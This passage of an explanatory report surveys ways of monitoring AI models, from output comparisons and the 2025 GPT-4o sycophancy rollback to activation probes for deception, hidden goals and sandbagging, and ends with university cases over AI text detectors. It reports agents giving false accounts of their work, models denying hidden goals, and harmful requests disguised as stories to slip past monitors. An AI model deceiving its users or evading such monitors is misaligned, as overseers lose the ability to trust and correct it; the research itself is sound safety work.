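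A flag shows that the answers differ from those of the published model, but it does not show why they differ or whether they are worse. The distance between two services was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy on programming tasks. One of Perplexity's services was about as far from the published Llama model as an entirely different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Gao and colleagues could not see what Perplexity had changed.

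Both tests need a reference model's answers to the same prompts. A hospital that uses an AI system to draft clinical notes usually has only one stream of notes, and each patient is different. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the betting method to this situation. Its monitor compares new texts with as few as 30 older ones and keeps updating its estimate of what has changed. In one version, an LLM proposes yes-or-no questions that might separate the old texts from the new.

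In a test on restaurant reviews, the researchers raised the share that mentioned ambiance from 52% to 88%. The monitor soon arrived at a question about ambiance and detected the change faster than monitors that looked for a fixed pattern. The researchers also tested the monitor on rheumatology notes from around the date of a known software update. It detected that doctors spent less effort restructuring drafts and removing unnecessary text after the update, as many of the rheumatologists also reported.

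A description of this kind is more useful to a hospital than an alarm alone. But the LLM may name something that only happened alongside the real cause, and with a single stream, a change in the doctors or patients can look like a change in the software. The guarantee is also weaker than that of Richter and colleagues' test, because it concerns the average time until a false alarm and the proof is exact only as the number of older texts grows without limit.

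### Answers to users with different names

Some differences between answers stay hidden because no user sees both answers. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, and a name often suggests a gender or ethnic background. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), tested whether the name affects the answers. The researchers took the first message from real chats and generated new answers to each one, changing only the stored name.

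One message asked for "ECE" projects, which could mean education or engineering. ChatGPT suggested both kinds, but in different proportions for users with different names. A woman who received education projects could not know what a man would have received. Even if she had asked again under a man's name, a different answer might have been due to chance.

To remove the effect of chance, the researchers subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes. Suppose women and men each get education projects half of the time and engineering projects the other half. A random pair of answers will then match the stereotype (education for the woman, engineering for the man) 25% of the time and reverse it 25% of the time, for a net rate of zero. If women get education projects 60% of the time and men 40%, the rates are 36% and 16%, for a net rate of 20%.

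Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each pair reflected a harmful stereotype. The researchers first told it which group had received each answer, and it labeled almost any difference as harmful, even when they swapped the groups. They then hid this information and had GPT-4o infer which answer would stereotypically go to each group.

In a random sample of chats, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% of answer pairs for every model. It was highest for story-writing requests, where the older GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The researchers found no significant difference in the accuracy or overall quality of the answers. A rate of 0.1% would be impossible to notice in one person's chats, but it amounts to 1,000 cases per million pairs.

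These rates depend on the accuracy of GPT-4o's judgments. The researchers compared those judgments with human raters' judgments on public chats. The correlation, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was 0.86 for gender stereotypes, 0.48 for which answer used simpler language, and only 0.34 for stereotypes about Hispanic users compared with White users. In one case, GPT-4o's rating gave complete certainty that one explanation of a grammar mistake used simpler language than another, while people were almost evenly split and slightly favored the other.

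The study also found small differences in style across tens of thousands of answers. Because GPT-4o is more sensitive to such differences than people are, a difference can be statistically significant even if readers would not notice it side by side. Eloundou and colleagues therefore present these results as a proof of concept. The study also changed only the name, so it did not measure bias triggered by what different groups ask about or how they write.

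### Good metrics before a bad update

Bulk measurements can also miss a problem that people notice. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the release. The model did well on standard test sets, including most of those for behavior, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had spent time chatting with the model said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it because of the positive response from users, a decision it now calls "the wrong call". It completed the release on April 25 and began to withdraw the model three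 days later.

None of the checks required for a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk and were researching related problems. The user trial was a poor substitute because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, and people may give an answer a thumbs-up because it flatters them. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, so the trial partly tested whether the model had become better at winning the kind of approval it had been trained to win.

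The testers' unease was a useful warning and a reason to investigate what the metrics left out, but it does not show that experts can reliably detect such problems. The testers had not identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI also does not report how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless. It has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a release on the basis of testers' concerns, even when user trials look good.

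### Faults that Claude's users noticed first

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the problem to three software faults. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration.

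The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, which would barely change an average over all requests. If the model normally solves 80% of 500 test tasks and every misrouted request failed, the score would fall by about 0.6 points, while chance alone typically moves it by about 1.8. Gao and colleagues' test would not help much either, since only about two of 250 answers would come from the wrong servers.

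Some users were affected much more than others, because a conversation that reached the wrong server was likely to stay there. These users could receive several poor answers in a row while other people noticed nothing. The fault spread after a routine change on August 29, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

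Anthropic says that its evaluations did not capture the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A test that scores only the final result can miss such mistakes. Anthropic also did not run its quality tests continuously on the systems that served customers, where the routing fault occurred. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

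Users' complaints alone were not enough to identify the cause. Early complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests, said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems, and added a check for unexpected characters.

In the spring of 2026, users were again the first to notice a decline. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in the product around the model. One was meant to delete old reasoning just once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it deleted reasoning at every later step too, so Claude seemed forgetful. Code reviews, automated tests and internal use all missed the bug because it appeared only in resumed sessions and an unrelated experiment hid it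 in most of Anthropic's own sessions.

In another change, Anthropic instructed the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both models tested, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. The drop could have been measured before the release, but Anthropic's tests at that stage missed it.

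## Tests of monitors that read a model's internal activity

A model's activations might show whether it had the correct answer internally when it stated something false, which no number of output comparisons can show. Reading the activations also takes little extra compute, because the model already computes them to produce an answer.

### How a probe turns activations into a verdict

An LLM processes text through a series of layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers. A *linear probe* is a simple monitor that uses the numbers from one layer. Building and using one takes six steps:

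1. Researchers collect examples and label them, for instance as honest or deceptive.
2. They run the examples through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer, often one near the middle.
3. A fitting procedure, usually logistic regression, gives each number in the list a weight, so that the weighted sum tends to be high for deceptive examples and low for honest ones. Together the weights define a direction, and the sum measures how far a token's activations lie along it.
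4. The probe calculates this sum for every token of a new text.
5. A pooling rule combines the token scores into one score for the text, for example by averaging them.
6. The researchers set a threshold using innocent texts. For a false positive rate of 1%, it is the score that only 1% of those texts exceed.

If each token had two activations instead of thousands, the weights might be 2 and −1. A token with activations of 1.5 and 0.5 would then score 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, and a token with activations of 0.5 and 1.5 would score −0.5. The two scores average 1.0.

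The rule for pooling token scores can decide whether a probe works at all. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of the test prompts hide a short harmful request in a huge amount of ordinary code. Suppose a prompt has 900,000 tokens, and the 50 tokens of the request score 5 while all the others score −1. The average score is −0.9997, compared with −1 without the request.

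Using the highest token score instead would catch the request, but among 900,000 harmless tokens a few will probably score high by chance. One of the new designs therefore averages the scores in every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

| Pooling rule | Long attack prompts missed | Long innocent prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights | 87.9% | 0.0% |
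| Highest token scores | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% |

These probes differ in more than pooling, since the one that takes a plain average is linear, while the other three first pass the activations through a small neural network. Kramár and colleagues trained all four only on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much.

Setting the threshold involves a value judgment. Kramár and colleagues minimized a weighted error in which a false alarm on an ordinary request counted ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless question about security. They considered false alarms on security questions more acceptable than those on ordinary requests.

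### Learning from honest and deceptive instructions

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues built an influential deception probe for *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). Natarajan, Jain and colleagues describe its training examples in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026). Each example began with an instruction to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world, followed by a simple factual statement, such as one about the blue whale. The researchers inserted the statement as the model's response instead of letting the model write its own, and used the same statement with both instructions.

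The probe did not use the last five tokens of the response, so its input included "The blue whale is the" but not the word that would make the sentence true or false. The labels recorded which instruction the model had received, not whether it had lied.

The probe still did well on far more complicated material. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception, in tests that included models concealing insider trading and models deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation.

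The probe transferred impressively from one-sentence facts, but Natarajan and colleagues note that it sometimes fired on completely honest responses. Later work found that probes of this type often flag fiction and role-play. One possible reason is that the probe partly learned to recognize pretending, since its deceptive examples all began with a request to pretend. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the honest examples began with one too.

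### Learning from known falsehoods

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tried to detect a narrower category, *knowing falsehoods*, which are statements that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone. Their training set, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 groups of sources. In nearly all of them, the transcript itself or common knowledge shows whether the final statement is false.

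Many examples end with a follow-up question from the user, such as "Did you answer accurately?" The honest reply depends on whether the model's previous answer was true, so the probe cannot succeed by associating "Yes" or "No" with lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues used an LLM to check the labels and estimate that 0.74% are wrong.

They then tested the probes on LLM agents working with software tools. Every agent had an ordinary task, and some were also told to carry out a hidden side task that the user had not requested. An LLM judge marked the first step toward the side task, and that step and all later ones counted as positive cases. Earlier steps and all steps by agents without a side task counted as negative cases.

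To score a step, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and filled in the agent's answer themselves, once as "No" and once as "Yes". They then compared the probe's scores for the two answers.

The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on one collection of tasks, SHADE-Arena, and 0.980 on another, BashArena. The best monitors that read the text of the agent's actions had AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.976. The differences in recall at a false positive rate of 1% were much larger. For each of the three largest agents, the best probe had higher recall than the text-reading monitors on both collections. When the agent was Qwen3.5-397B, the probe's recall was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of a monitor using Kimi K3, a large open-weight LLM.

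Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on the innocent steps of the test itself, so the rate could be higher on new tasks. The rate also applies to each step, so a long honest task gives the probe many chances to raise a false alarm.

The text-reading monitors did not have the agent's written reasoning or system prompt, and they might have done better with the reasoning. Commercial models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did worse than the best open-weight monitors because their providers blocked some requests. The result supports using probes where an agent's reasoning is unavailable or unreliable, but it does not show that probes outperform every text-reading monitor.

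The agents had also been told to pursue the side task, which may leave different traces from a model's own decision to do so. Detecting the instruction cannot alone explain the high scores, because a probe that did only that would also have flagged the agent's earlier steps. On BashArena, the researchers had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task" because vaguer questions produced false positives in long episodes, and an overseer might not know what to ask about.

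### The same denial from different models

Probes have a clearer advantage when the text contains no evidence of the lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Two such models could deny having the same goal when only one of them had it, so one was lying and the other was telling the truth. In one such comparison, the probe had an AUROC of 0.995 and caught 94% of the lies at a false positive rate of 3%.

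Results varied more across eight models with hidden goals. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for a model trained to do badly at mathematics. That model may not have represented its goal while denying it. When the researchers included an example of the hidden behavior in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

A much simpler measure did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with the probe's 0.908. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie. A model can output a denial even when it gives an admission an unusually high probability.

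Another experiment shows how an audit could fail. The researchers trained a model to steer business customers who asked about computer chips toward Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider. It behaved normally for users of the free version. When the model falsely denied this goal to business customers, the probe caught 94% of the denials at a false positive rate of 2%, but it flagged only 2% of the model's denials to free users.

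Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts for free users may "believe" it has no such goal. If so, the probe could be working correctly, but an auditor who tested only the free version would be falsely reassured about what the model does for paying customers.

Some models provide a test without special training. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. They sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that the models have learned the facts. Casademunt and colleagues selected 90 questions and took reference facts from a model without this censorship.

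A censored model that was simply asked to classify its own responses did almost as well as an uncensored model. Linear probes trained on unrelated material were about as accurate and took less compute. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes also worked well on these questions, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 for every model except the smallest. But the researchers excluded answers that their judge considered neither clearly true nor clearly false, which made the task easier.

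These results weaken the case for reading activations when a model correctly classifies its own false statements if asked. Smith and colleagues point out that asking may stop working if a model is trying to maintain a lie, in which case probes would be more useful.

### A high AUROC with few detections

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on agents that gave users misleading reports of everyday computer tasks. In one task, an agent had to forward the return label for a cabinet, but the file was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another wrote its own text file, sent it under the original filename and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher for task completion.

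An LLM compared each report with the record of what the agent had seen and done. Zhang and colleagues then trained a probe to recognize explicit false claims. They ran the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and used its activations rather than the agents' own. The probe therefore could not detect anything in an agent's internal state that had left no trace in the transcript.

The test included 37 Gemini runs that contained false claims and 295 that did not. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but its recall depended heavily on the threshold. It caught 7 of the 37 (18.9%) at a false positive rate of 1%, 21 (56.8%) at 2%, and all 37 at 5%.

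The practical consequences also depend on the base rate. The next table shows what would happen in a million items if one in 1,000 were a true case.

| False positive rate | True cases caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 189 of 1,000 | 9,990 | 1.9% |
| 2% | 568 of 1,000 | 19,980 | 2.8% |
| 5% | 1,000 of 1,000 | 49,950 | 2.0% |

At the strictest threshold, the probe would miss 811 true cases, and a reviewer would have to check about 54 alarms to find a correct one.

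This calculation applies both rates to the same item, but Zhang and colleagues measured recall per run and false positives per turn. The agents averaged 16 turns per run. If turns were independent, a false positive rate of 1% per turn would mean a false alarm in about 15% of harmless runs. Turns in the same run are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure could be lower.

The recall is also uncertain, because 7 detections in 37 cases are compatible with a true recall of about 10% to 34%. The study is a preliminary test of one probe on another model's activations, so it does not establish how well probes generally work on agents. Hollinsworth and colleagues read the acting model's own activations and had far more training data, and either difference might explain why their probes did better.

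Even so, a probe like this could be useful as a first filter. If it really caught nearly every case at a false positive rate of 5%, a slower and more accurate check would have to examine only about one item in 20.

### Probes that work on one kind of deception

Natarajan and colleagues tested whether one probe could detect many kinds of deception. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the honest and deceptive instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, and no other factor explained more than 3%. In a repeat of the experiment on the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

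They then wrote instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and compared the resulting probes on ten test sets:

| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' original instructions | 0.689 |
| One set of instructions used for all ten test sets | 0.721 |
| The best instructions for each test set | 0.797 |

The original instructions worked almost perfectly (AUROC 0.984) in a game where the model had been told to lie. When a model did badly on a test on purpose, their AUROC was 0.518, barely above chance, and instructions about concealment raised it to 0.657. When a model under pressure made false statements about known facts, instructions about pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697.

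The figures for the best instructions are too optimistic, because the researchers tried all the probes on each test set and reported the best result, and some probes would have done well by luck. An overseer would have to choose the instructions before knowing the answers. Natarajan and colleagues report that experiments on artificial data support choosing a probe in advance if the type of deception is known. They recommend that organizations decide which kinds of deception worry them most and use probes designed for those.

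Hollinsworth and colleagues' results suggest a different solution, training more complex probes on a much wider range of falsehoods. Performance on SHADE-Arena was still improving when they had used all their training data. Their success on agents and hidden goals counts against the idea that every kind of deception needs its own probe, but it does not refute Natarajan and colleagues' finding about probes trained on a single pair of instructions.

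Both approaches assume that the activations contain usable information. Natarajan and colleagues confirmed this by training a separate probe on part of each test set and testing it on the rest. Nine of the ten probes had an AUROC of at least 0.993. However, the probes could have learned quirks of their own test sets, and an overseer would need labeled examples of the deception in question to train one.

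### Truth probes that reverse

An AUROC of 0.374 is worse than guessing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* gives a possible explanation for such a score other than the model hiding the truth from the probe. Its experiments use a game in which a model sees a secret value of 0 or 1 and should tell an ally the value and a rival the opposite.

| Asked by | Secret value | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
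| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose researchers train a truth probe only on conversations with allies. In those conversations the secret value and the required answer are always the same, so researchers cannot tell from the labels which of the two the probe has learned. In conversations with rivals the two are always opposite, so a probe that has learned the required answer will be wrong about the secret value every time.

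This happened with a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned through rewards to lie to every rival. Averaged over three training runs, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on conversations with rivals, and therefore 0.994 for the required answer, since the two figures must add up to one. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals reached 1.000 for the truth, so the secret value was still recoverable from the model's activations.

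Mixed training contexts solve the problem in this game, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels, because the mixed probe also had about twice as many training examples. The prompt also stated the secret value, so the probe may have just found a retained copy of it. When the model had to infer the value, none of the tested versions lied reliably. Outside a game, mixed training would require examples of deception with known true answers, which are much harder to collect than honest examples.

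Retraining a probe can create a similar illusion. The researcher tried 14 wordings of the system prompt on one unchanged Llama model. When a new probe was trained on conversations with allies for each wording, the AUROC on conversations with rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. With one fixed probe, it never fell below 0.875. For one wording, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, although both were perfectly accurate on conversations with allies. A good result on honest conversations is therefore not enough to validate a deception probe.

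Further training of the monitored model can also weaken a monitor, even if nobody intended it to.

### Deciding which examples are lies

Smith and colleagues doubt that researchers can yet label strategic deception with confidence, and they describe three ways an apparent lie may be something else.

The model may be playing a role in these tests. In the insider-trading test that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used, the prompt tells the model to act as a trading bot called Alpha, so when the bot denies having had a tip, it is unclear whether the model is trying to mislead anyone. Another test casts the model as a secret agent who has to hide a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its reply like a scene from a novel, describing its own rigid posture. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it often answered that an AI safety researcher would.

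The model may also be following an instruction. One prompt included a multiple-choice question about viruses, a statement that a correct answer would help make a biological weapon, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter but then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan, which a model trying to fool the user would be unlikely to do.

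Finally, the prompt may change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini in a prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. By contrast, when Gemini was playing a secret agent, it dropped the role almost every time they told it to stop role-playing. If the Qwen prompt really changed Gemini's belief about its identity, then Gemini was mistaken rather than lying when it said "I am Qwen".

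Smith and colleagues suggest testing whether a model's behavior changes with what its audience believes. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining even when its owner is clearly skeptical, it has probably just learned that whining gets the door opened. A model that adjusted its story to what the listener already knew would be better evidence that it was acting strategically.

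Researchers could also label examples by the model's written reasoning. This works when the model writes that it plans to deceive someone, but it would mislabel deception as honest whenever the model does not write about it. A probe trained on such examples might detect only talk about deception.

Hollinsworth and colleagues focus on knowing falsehoods, so they don't have to establish intent, but they still have to know what the model believes. In one test, they asked the model multiple-choice questions ten times each and kept the questions it answered the same way every time. They then added a hint that pointed to a different answer and counted a switch as a falsehood. This is reasonable evidence, but a convincing hint could also change the model's belief, as the prompt about Qwen may have done.

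Researchers may need only a few trustworthy examples to train a probe. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes on one to ten positive examples and hundreds or thousands of negative ones. On average, this worked better than using equal numbers of each. The best probes' AUROC rose by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonest answers.

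They also had an LLM write additional spam. Doubling the number of examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Increasing the number to 10 or 20 times the original made the probes worse, apparently because they began to learn the LLM's style. Spam is a much simpler concept than strategic deception. Even a small set of examples is useful only if the labels are right.

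### Probes in production

Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini avoid much of the difficulty with labels because they look for cyberattack requests instead of lies. Cybersecurity experts can judge such requests without knowing what the model believes. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini.

The probe the researchers selected for further experiments had a weighted error of 2.6% in their tests, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompts, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The researchers also combined the two in a *cascade*, which accepts prompts that the probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold, and sends the uncertain cases to the LLM.

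When the LLM read about 8% of the prompts, the cascade made fewer errors than either monitor alone. Another setting outperformed Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is more certain than the improvement in accuracy.

The monitors still have a serious weakness against deliberately disguised requests. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite harmful requests as stories and checked that the stories still produced harmful answers. The selected probe missed 42% of the stories, and Flash missed 21%. They acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

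Anthropic has also developed probes to detect misuse, including attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ uses a linear probe that combines activations from several layers and scores text as it streams.

### Translating activations into text

A probe can answer only the question it was trained on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a more open-ended method, developed at Anthropic. It uses two additional copies of the monitored model:

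1. One copy receives the activations for a token and writes a description of them.
2. The other copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the original activations.
3. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

The description has to contain information about the activations, since the second copy has nothing else to work from. An auditor can read the description without deciding in advance what to look for.

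Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so in its output. This matters because a model that recognizes a test might behave better than it would in normal use. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, and those given such descriptions did better than those using other methods.

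The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or understandable to people, so a description could help with the reconstruction and still contain a false detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings about Claude with other methods. In quantitative tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training continued, but an overseer would still need to know how often each kind of statement is wrong.

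Interest in such tools has grown as written reasoning has become less useful for oversight. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are "poorly understood".

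Lindsey writes that improving, evaluating and deploying monitors that inspect activations directly is more urgent because written reasoning may reveal less in future. Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses on this kind of safety work, including detecting misaligned behavior that a model does not put into words.

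## Case reports: penalties based on detector scores

Text detectors already affect people's grades and careers, so institutions have had to decide what a score alone proves. In January 2023, OpenAI released a free detector that, in its own tests, caught 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. If a teacher ran 1,000 essays through it, 100 of them written by an LLM, it would flag 26 of those and 81 written by students, so about three quarters of its flags would be wrong. OpenAI warned in *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) against using the detector as "a primary decision-making tool", and withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

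Detectors have improved a great deal since then. Institutions still disagree about whether a flag should start an investigation or end one.

### Washington State University cancels its detector

In February 2026, Washington State University stopped paying for the AI detector made by Turnitin, whose plagiarism software it still uses. The university's vice provost, Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, gave instructors three reasons:

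- Instructors had run 148,547 assessments through the detector in the fall of 2024. Even at a false positive rate of 1%, the low end of what Davis understood Turnitin to claim, it would have flagged about 1,485 pieces of work that students had written themselves.
- Students were increasingly distressed and angry about accusations that they considered false.
- Only instructors could see the detector's output, so students could not raise a problem before an instructor saw the score.

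The figure of 1,485 false flags is an estimate, since nobody counted them. It also applies the 1% rate to every assessment, although only human-written work can be falsely flagged. If an LLM had written a tenth of the assessments, the estimate would be 1,337. The rate itself is a larger source of doubt. Turnitin claims a false positive rate below 1% for documents in which it attributes more than 20% of the text to AI. Campus Technology's *Turnitin* (2023) reports that the company checked this on 800,000 academic texts from before ChatGPT. Davis pointed to other studies that found higher rates, especially for neurodivergent students and those writing in a second language.

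Davis also reported that 33% of the AI-use cases that reached the university's hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended with a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's result was the only evidence. The boards decided only that the evidence was insufficient, and some of those students may have used an LLM, so 33% is not a false positive rate. The figure does show that instructors were bringing cases that relied only on a detector, even though university policy already barred them.

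WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* records faculty members' objections to the cancellation and a response. They asked why the university had acted mid-semester without consulting the Senate, and what data supported the statements about students' distress. They also asked what would replace the detector, particularly in writing-heavy online courses, when the university was buying and promoting AI products. They argued that Davis was cancelling the tool over a use that the rules already prohibited. Some instructors treated a flag only as a reason to look further, for instance by comparing an essay with the student's earlier work.

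The response attributed the timing to the subscription's renewal date and agreed that instructors should have had more notice, but it offered no replacement tool. The hearing figures support Davis on the prohibited use, because a student has still been accused even if a rule stops a weak case at the hearing. The figures do not show that instructors who used flags more carefully did any harm.

Davis did not suggest that instructors rely on their own reading instead. The memo cites the study by Russell and colleagues as evidence that even experts can wrongly flag 4% or more of human texts, and concludes that suspicion of AI use is not enough to find a student responsible. Inexperienced readers in that study did far worse, so an untrained instructor who relies on their own reading instead of a detector could accuse many more innocent students.

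### How often a flag on student work is wrong

The chance that a flagged student is innocent depends on how common AI use is. Suppose that 10% of Washington State's 148,547 assessments involved AI, and that the detector flagged 85% of those and 1% of the rest. It would flag about 12,626 assessments correctly and about 1,337 incorrectly, so about one flag in ten would be false.

With the same detector and a different base rate, the result changes greatly:

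| Assessments that involved AI | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,263 | 1,471 | 54% |
| 5% | 6,313 | 1,411 | 18% |
| 10% | 12,626 | 1,337 | 10% |
| 30% | 37,879 | 1,040 | 3% |
| 50% | 63,132 | 743 | 1% |

As AI use spreads, each flag becomes more credible, but the number of wrongly flagged assessments falls only slowly. Even if half of all assessments involved AI, hundreds of students who had not used it could face an accusation in one term, and they would find it harder to convince anyone of their innocence.

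The false positive rate matters more here than the recall. At a base rate of 10%, raising the recall to the 97% that Turnitin has claimed would lower the share of flags that are false only from 9.6% to 8.5%. Doubling the false positive rate to 2% would raise that share from 9.6% to 17.5%.

Nobody knows the true base rate, but the share of texts that a detector flags gives a rough estimate. According to Times Higher Education's *Turnitin says one in 10 university essays are partly AI-written*, Turnitin's detector found more than 20% AI writing in 10.3% of submissions in 2023. With a recall of 85% and a false positive rate of 1%, the base rate would be (0.103 − 0.01) / (0.85 − 0.01), or about 11%. Holzwarth and colleagues used the same calculation for marker words. This estimate is an average over many universities and courses. For essays that students write by hand in a supervised room, the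 base rate should be close to zero, so nearly every flag would be false.

If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest assignments and its errors are independent, a student who submits 40 honest assignments has a 33% chance of at least one false flag. If the errors depend on the student's writing style instead, fewer students would be flagged, but some would be flagged several times. An instructor could easily mistake repeated flags for a pattern of cheating.

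### Newby v. Adelphi University

A dispute at Adelphi University in New York State shows how much can go wrong after a detector returns a score. The judge, Marber (2026), describes the procedure in detail in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*.

Orion Newby was a first-year student in a program for students with autism and similar conditions. In November 2024, he wrote an essay for a world civilization course with help from one of the program's tutors. The professor gave it a zero and reported him for using AI, citing a Turnitin score of 100%. According to the professor's report, Newby denied that AI wrote the essay but said he used Grammarly, a writing program with generative features. According to Newby's petition, he denied using it to write the essay.

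A Turnitin score of 100% means that the detector classified all of the text as AI-generated, not that the probability of AI use is 100%. The two are easy to confuse. The law firm Steptoe, for example, describes detectors' percentages as likelihoods in its advice to universities.

Newby sent the university's academic integrity officer a written denial. His parents had run the essay through two other detectors, which both returned a 0% chance of AI writing, and he included those results. On December 3 the officer notified him that he was responsible. He had to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or lose the ability to register for courses.

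The next day the professor told Newby by email that he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, but that its system "defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". He encouraged Newby to contest it. Newby appealed to the same officer, who rejected the appeal two days later, saying that a group of faculty had found the professor's evidence sufficient.

New York courts give private universities wide discretion over discipline. They ask only whether a university acted arbitrarily or failed to follow its own rules in substance. Marber ruled against Adelphi in January 2026 for several reasons:

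- The professor's email undermined the accusation on which the later decisions depended.
- Adelphi had not given Newby the chance to have an adviser of his choice, as its code of conduct promised.
- The officer had not considered the results from the other two detectors, although the code promised a meaningful opportunity to be heard.
- The officer who issued the finding also decided the appeal, which made the right to appeal meaningless.

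Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to remove it from Newby's record. In court papers quoted by Newsday, Adelphi had called Turnitin "reliable, accurate and an important tool" and said the professor had also relied on the essay's content and on ten years of full-time teaching.

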